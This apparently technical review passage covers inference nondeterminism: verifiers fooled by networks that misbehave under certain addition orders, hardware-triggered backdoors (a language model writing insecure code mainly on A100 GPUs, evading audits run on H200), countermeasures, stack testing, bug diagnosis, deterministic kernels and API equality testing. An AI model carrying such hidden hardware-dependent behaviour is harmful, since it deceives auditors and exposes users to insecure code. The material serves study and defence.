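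They then altered an MNIST network so that it worked normally in some environments and mislabelled almost everything in others. With PyTorch on a GPU, one version was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one. The team tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of them.

| What the network's behaviour depended on | Configurations that missed it |
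|---|---|
| number format | all 10 |
| order of addition, easy to detect | none |
| order of addition, harder to detect | 6 (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and three configurations of β-CROWN) |
| order of addition, hardest to detect | all 10 |

DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono detected the harder case. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since these verifiers may use wider limits or happen to add numbers in a different order.

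The hardest network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested, so one could argue that the verifiers missed no real danger. Szász and colleagues reply that listing every order of operations a complex environment might use is very hard, so a verifier should cover all of them. That is a fair demand if a certificate names no stack, but if it names one, the verifier only has to cover the orders that stack can use.

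They propose that verifiers should target the deployed network, but do not offer such a verifier. They expect it to need strong assumptions about the environment. If execution is deterministic, the verifier can use the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the network, and its bounds will contain the network's result. Such a proof would have to be redone after any change to the order. Murray's approach does not assume a particular order, but needs a larger margin.

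Jia and Rinard advised developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. They also warned against certifying a slightly larger distance as a safety buffer, because nothing guarantees that the buffer is large enough. One of their suggestions would remove the dependence on the stack. If every activation is a multiple of s and every weight is a multiple of t, then every exact sum of their products is a multiple of st. If no stack's error exceeds E and st is greater than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of st gives the exact result on every stack. However, it is difficult to train a network that is accurate and robust with such coarse numbers.

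### Models that behave differently on purpose

In 2026 two teams produced models whose behaviour depends on the hardware. Möller and colleagues built image classifiers that gave chosen images different labels on different NVIDIA GPUs but otherwise performed almost normally. Loose, Mächtle and colleagues did the same with language models in *FLOATDOOR*. One of their models wrote insecure code in 49.0% of test tasks on an A100 but in only 15.7% on an H200, while its scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two points. An auditor who tested this model only on the H200 could approve it for use on the A100.

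Both attacks require someone to alter the weights before deployment, for example by uploading a manipulated model to a public site. They are a reason to worry about models from untrusted sources, but they do not show that ordinary models behave this way.

Both teams also tested countermeasures. The table shows how much of the hardware-dependent behaviour survived each one.

| Model | Countermeasure | Behaviour that survived | Drawback |
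|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | add noise to the input | most of it with weak noise, little with strong noise | strong noise may reduce accuracy |
| Image classifiers | change the batch size | between almost none and almost all | unreliable |
| Image classifiers | switch from FP32 to mixed precision | about 10% to 25% | incomplete |
| Image classifiers | one training step on clean data | 0% to 6% | changes the weights |
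| Language model | run everything in FP32 | under 1% | slower |
| Language model | remove 10% of the weights | under 1% | changes the weights |
| Language model | add random noise to the weights | 65% with moderate noise, under 12% with more | the strongest noise ruined the model |

Möller and colleagues recommend further training, which left less than 1% of the behaviour in each type of classifier after three steps. But training or pruning produces a new model, so earlier proofs and test results do not apply to it. Kaya's quantisation experiments showed that even small changes to the weights can shift a model's refusals.

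The results for FP32 seem to conflict. Switching to FP32 disabled the language model's hidden behaviour, but the image classifiers kept theirs in FP32. This is probably because Möller and colleagues had prepared their classifiers for FP32, while Loose and colleagues switched a finished model to it. If so, the protection came from changing the arithmetic after the attack, and an attacker who expected FP32 might get around it. Loose and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the countermeasures against an attacker who plans for them. They also tested the countermeasures only on a model that marked its output with an invisible character to identify the hardware, not on the one that wrote insecure code. Until such defences are standard, they consider a trusted source for the weights the only practical safeguard that does not slow the model down.

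## How to test an AI serving stack and make it repeatable

Murray's certificates cover small classifiers. A team that moves a language model to another GPU or inference engine has no such proof, so it has to run the same prompts on both stacks and compare the answers.

### A test in six steps

1. Record both stacks in full. The record should include the engine and its version, the attention kernels (which combine information from different tokens), the type and number of GPUs, the driver, the number formats and the batch-size limits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists the attention implementation and the GPU model ahead of batch size among the factors that change outputs. A label such as "FP8 cache" is too vague, as the results for Qwen-2.5-7B showed.
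2. Align the inputs. The team should compare the token numbers that each engine passes to the model, because the same text can produce different tokens. It should also set every decoding option explicitly, since hidden defaults caused the largest gaps between engines.
3. Run the old stack twice and count the labels that change. This gives the level of noise. The runs need realistic traffic, because on an idle server the batches hardly vary. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the organisation behind SGLang reports up to 18 different outputs from 50 trials of one prompt on an unchanged stack.
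4. Run the same safety and capability prompts on both stacks. Programming problems alone would have missed nearly all the changes in DriftBench. The set should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since the new stack may refuse too much.
5. Read the flips by hand, without knowing which stack wrote which answer. In the paired batching study, fewer than a third of the reviewed changes were real.
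6. Report each direction separately, next to the same two counts from the rerun.

Suppose a team tests 2,000 prompts and gets these results after the review:

| Comparison | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe |
|---|---|---|
| Old stack, first run and rerun | 14 | 12 |
| Old stack and new stack | 41 | 15 |

The rerun accounts for most of the 15 changes from unsafe to safe answers, but only about a third of the 41 changes from safe to unsafe. McNemar's test on the second row gives (41 − 15)² / 56 ≈ 12.1, well above the threshold of 3.84, so the new stack is probably less safe on prompts like these. The total of 56 flips alone would not show this.

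### How many prompts to use

If a share p of prompts would flip, the chance that n independent prompts show no flip is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the team finds no flips in 300 prompts, it can rule out a flip rate above about 1%. Kadadekar estimates a rate of 0.16% when only the batch changes, and ruling that out would take about 1,900 prompts with no flips. If the true rate were 0.16%, a test with 300 prompts would find no flips 62% of the time.

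The bound rises with every flip:

| Flips found | Upper bound with 300 prompts | Upper bound with 1,900 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.33% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.55% |

To bound the rate of changes from safe to unsafe, n should include only the prompts that got a safe answer on the old stack, because the others cannot change in that direction.

Measuring the net change takes a different calculation. If a share g of prompts flips in either direction, a 95% confidence interval of ±d for the net change needs roughly

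n = 3.84 g / d².

Measuring the net effect to within ±1 percentage point takes about 770 prompts if 2% flip, but about 9,200 if 24% flip, as in Vitale's migration to the B200. The more prompts flip, the harder it is to measure the net effect, even when that effect is small.

Both calculations assume that the team drew its prompts independently from the population it wants to describe. Rewordings of the same request are not independent. If 300 prompts are 30 requests worded ten ways each, and all wordings of a request give the same result, the bound is 3/30, or 10%.

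The choice of test prompts matters as much. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B was far less stable on copyright-related prompts than on self-harm prompts. A perfect result on self-harm prompts is therefore no evidence of stability on copyright prompts, and a separate 1% bound for each category needs 300 prompts per category. An attacker who searches for requests that the model only just refuses, rather than picking prompts at random, may find flips far more often than the bound suggests.

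### Finding the cause of a difference

When the two stacks disagree by more than the noise, the team needs to know whether the new one has a bug or just rounds differently. Comparing their answers is a poor way to tell. For example, a bug in vLLM lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a common-sense benchmark by nearly 30% without any error message. The engine had applied sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on a limited number of earlier tokens, to every layer instead of five out of six. Developers took three months to find the bug.

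Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, automated the search by comparing the model's intermediate values on the faulty engine with those on a trusted reference, usually Hugging Face's transformers library. Their system uses a language model as an agent and works in three stages:

1. It matches the parts of the model in the two programs. This is not always one to one, since vLLM combines three matrix multiplications of the attention layer into one.
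2. It writes code that brings the matched values into the same shape, for example by joining the three results from the reference.
3. It follows the calculation from the start and looks for the first part after which the error stays high.

The last stage has to distinguish bugs from rounding. Let X_T be the output of some part of the model on the suspect engine, X_R the reference's output in the same low precision, and Y_R the reference's output in FP32. The error ratio is

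R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The denominator measures how much error low precision causes by itself. If that error is 0.020 and the suspect engine is off by 0.021, the ratio is about 1 and rounding is a sufficient explanation. If the suspect engine is off by 0.2, the ratio is about 10.

Gu and colleagues set the alarm threshold at a ratio of 1.5. In correct parts of the models, the 99th percentile of the ratios was at most 1.41, while the parts with bugs had ratios from 3.1 to over 1,000. A ratio near 1 means only that the differences between stacks are no larger than rounding normally causes. Differences of that size can still change a model's answers, including whether it refuses a request.

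On 17 real bugs from vLLM and SGLang, Ekka had the faulty part among its three suspects in 80% of first attempts. With five attempts per bug, it found 88%. A diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also diagnosed four new bugs, which the developers confirmed:

- a missing start token for Gemma 3
- a fault in recording CUDA graphs for a speech-recognition model
- a faulty attention kernel for Qwen 2
- a wrong normalisation step in an image generator.

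The Qwen 2 bug also appears in the list of 17, so the two results overlap slightly.

The 17 bugs are not a random sample, because the team left out seven candidates that occurred only on hardware it did not use (five on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and two on AMD's). The method's success rate on chip-specific bugs is therefore unknown, and these bugs matter most after a move to new hardware. Gu and colleagues also consider the method less suitable for hardware corruption and for bugs that depend on the timing of requests, because these leave no stable difference to trace. Anthropic's top-k bug would be hard to trace with this method, since it could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

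Even where Ekka does not apply, the causes it was built for are common. Of the 70 resolved bug reports in the Ekka study, about half were traced to the model's code or its kernels and 31% to the rest of the engine. The remaining 19% were purely numerical, with no mistake in the logic.

### Kernels that always add in the same order

Batch-invariant kernels remove most of the noise from step 3. They always divide each sum the same way, so the other requests in the batch no longer affect the order of addition.

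SGLang's handling of long prompts shows what this involves. Suppose two prompts have 6,000 tokens each and the engine processes at most 8,192 tokens at a time. By default, it takes the whole first prompt and fills the remaining space with 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of the first prompt determines where the second is cut. In its deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens, whatever the length of the first prompt. Here it takes 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves 144 places empty.

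The engine must also stop choosing kernels according to the batch. *Detent* (2026) points out that FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of attention kernels, chooses its tile width and the number of pieces it splits each sum into based on the batch. When a model runs on several GPUs, the method for combining their results can also depend on how much data the batch sends. SGLang avoids the FlashAttention-3 problem by preventing it from splitting sums.

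LMSYS tested Qwen3-8B with three sets of attention kernels. Over 50 trials, most prompts produced several different outputs in normal mode, but every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode.

SGLang can also make random sampling repeatable. It adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, which is equivalent to drawing tokens according to their probabilities. The noise comes from a seed, so the same seed and the same scores always give the same token. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says seeds also work without the deterministic mode. A tester can therefore use the same seed on the old and new versions of a stack, and only differences in the scores can change the text.

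#### Current support

The deterministic modes do not work on every stack. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta version.

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onward, three generations of AMD Instinct, Intel GPUs | NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs, Huawei's Ascend chips |
| How to turn it on | `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` | `--enable-deterministic-inference` |
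| Known limits | on several GPUs, some unusual layer sizes are unsupported | prefix caching does not work with FlashInfer, one of the attention libraries |

Support has widened quickly. An earlier version of vLLM's page listed only NVIDIA's H100, H200, B100 and B200. SGLang's mode covered only one or two GPUs when it launched in 2025, because four partial sums, unlike two, can be grouped in several ways when they are added.

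A listed GPU still needs testing. One of vLLM's own tests turns on batch invariance and checks that speculative decoding leaves the output unchanged. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The developer monishver11 reports in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* that this test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 but passed on other hardware. SGLang includes a test that a team can run on its own machines to count distinct outputs, and the count should be one.

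#### The cost in speed

Fixed kernels are slower because they don't use the optimisations that suit each batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) measured the slowdown on a single matrix multiplication, and *BlockLock* (2026) measured it for whole answers from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

| Measurement | Effect of batch invariance |
|---|---|
| One matrix multiplication (*LLM-42*) | 63% lower throughput |
| SGLang with FlashInfer or FlashAttention-3 (LMSYS) | 24% to 46% more time, 34% on average |
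| SGLang with Triton kernels (LMSYS) | 45% to 55% more time |
| vLLM (*BlockLock*) | more than twice the time |

These figures come from different models, machines and versions, so they do not show that SGLang is faster than vLLM. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducible research. A company also cannot easily limit the slowdown to the customers who need deterministic output. In an experiment with 11 simultaneous requests, *LLM-42* found that one deterministic request cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, because all 11 had to use the slower kernels.

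Several newer systems keep the fast kernels and hold the batch's shape constant instead. If the engine always processes four requests, adding dummies when fewer arrive, changes in load don't cause the library to switch kernels. *CoRun* (2026) explains that this places a weaker requirement on the kernels, because a request's result may depend on the batch's size, but not on the request's position in the batch or the content of the other requests. In *BlockLock*'s tests with four requests per batch, this approach added 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's running time. The overhead could differ on a busy server with much larger batches.

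Teams that test in one of these modes should also serve in it. If they test with batch-invariant kernels and then switch to the standard ones for speed, they have changed the stack after the test.

### Why a repeatable stack can still differ from another

Batch invariance guarantees the same result every time on one stack, but not the same result across different stacks. Two stacks can each be repeatable and still round to different totals if they group the terms of a sum differently. A model may therefore refuse a request every time on one stack and answer it every time on the other.

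Two stacks produce identical results only if they use the same number formats, order of addition and rounding in every operation. *CoRun* describes tree-based kernels that achieve part of this by adding numbers in a fixed hierarchy, however many GPUs share the work. Extending this to different types of GPU would mean giving up the kernels that make each type fast.

Repeatability is still valuable when comparing stacks. If each stack gives the same answer every time, the noise in step 3 disappears, and any difference in the text must come from the change of stack. One run per prompt is then enough under greedy decoding.

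#### LayerCast

Calculating in higher precision reduces the differences between stacks without forcing them to add numbers in the same order. LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues, stores weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. Every BF16 number is also an FP32 number, so the conversion loses nothing. All stacks therefore start from identical weights and can differ only through the much smaller rounding errors of FP32 arithmetic.

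LayerCast needs less memory than full FP32 but no less arithmetic, so much of FP32's extra running time presumably remains.

LayerCast reduces the differences between stacks but cannot eliminate them, and Yuan and colleagues did not test how often refusals still flip when it is used. Turning on LayerCast or batch-invariant kernels also changes the arithmetic, so results from before the switch need to be compared with new ones.

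### Testing a model behind an API

API customers usually cannot carry out the first step of the test, because the provider does not disclose the stack. They can still compare the API's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, or with its own earlier answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. The customer samples several answers to each prompt from both services and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The test estimates

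D = average k within the first service + average k within the second − 2 × average k between them.

Suppose two answers from the reference agree at 30 of 50 positions on average, two from the API agree at 34, and one from each agree at 25. Then D = 30 + 34 − 2 × 25 = 14. If the services had the same distribution, the three averages would differ only by chance and D would be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the customer shuffles the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating D each time.

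With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation and watermarking, so it detected a typical change about three times out of four. It was much weaker at distinguishing FP16 from FP32. A pass is therefore useful evidence against heavy quantisation but not against small numerical differences.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published. At the 1% significance level they used, chance alone would explain fewer than one of these. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, whose services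 all passed. The results are too old to be used to judge these providers today.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another method, which needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The customer also draws about 100 answers from a local copy of the model and ranks the API's answer among them, using the local copy's probabilities. If the API runs the same model in the same way, every rank is equally likely. Ranks clustered at one end suggest that something has changed.

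Neither test measures safety. A service may write differently from the reference but refuse just as reliably, or it may match the reference on encyclopaedia articles but differ on dangerous requests. Customers can choose the prompts, so a safety team should run the test on the kinds of requests its model has to refuse, and label the answers as well.

#### Checks by the model's developer

Developers of open models have their own reason to test providers, because customers may blame the model for a provider's mistakes. Moonshot AI publishes a vendor verifier that compares other companies' Kimi K2 services with its own. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner reports that similarity to the official service was up to 38.45 points lower for some vendors. A similar comparison for DeepSeek V3.1 showed gaps of up to 19.08 points.

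These gaps are large, but they do not show what went wrong. To interpret them, a customer would also need to know how closely two runs of the official service match each other. A low score is a good reason to run safety tests on that vendor's service, though the tests are still needed when the score is high.

A 2026 position paper, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, proposes that researchers who rely on an API publish a small test kit with their results. The kit would contain prompts with expected outcomes (such as a refusal), a machine-readable record of the test conditions, and a script for rerunning the tests. A company could use the same kit to recheck a safety result months later. The paper also proposes that providers publish version numbers and change logs that reflect changes in behaviour.

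### Identifying the stack from its answers

Numerical differences between stacks are consistent enough to reveal which stack a provider uses. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) identified the engine, the attention kernels and the GPU from the text of the answers alone.

They built 30 stacks from four engines, six sets of attention kernels and three NVIDIA GPUs, and ran three small models on each. Their prompts bring the model close to a tie between two answers or exercise a particular part of the engine. Some ask yes-or-no questions, and others ask the model to repeat a rare string, report a number hidden in a long text, or write the same sentence 100 times. Asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, Qwen2.5-7B gave "yes" a probability of 38% on an A100 with SGLang and 56% on an H100 with TensorRT-LLM, so with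 greedy decoding the first stack answers "no" and the second "yes". A classifier learned each stack's pattern of answers.

| Component | Guessing at random | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| Attention kernels | 17% | 100% | 71% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 58% |

The last two columns are averages over the three models, with 50 answers to each prompt. With greedy decoding, as few as 113 prompts were enough to identify all three components.

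The perfect score is not very surprising, because each test stack had also supplied training data and repeated its earlier answers. The method can recognise only stacks that the tester has already built. Building them is feasible for open models, but Wimbauer and colleagues consider it infeasible for the proprietary systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The tester must also know the model and the provider's system prompt.

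Customers could use the method to check that a provider runs the GPU it advertises, or to notice that the engine has changed and the safety tests need to be rerun. Attackers could use it to learn which engine a service runs and exploit that engine's known security flaws. To prevent identification, either every stack would have to compute the same numbers or the provider would have to add noise to its answers, and the noise would make deterministic decoding impossible.
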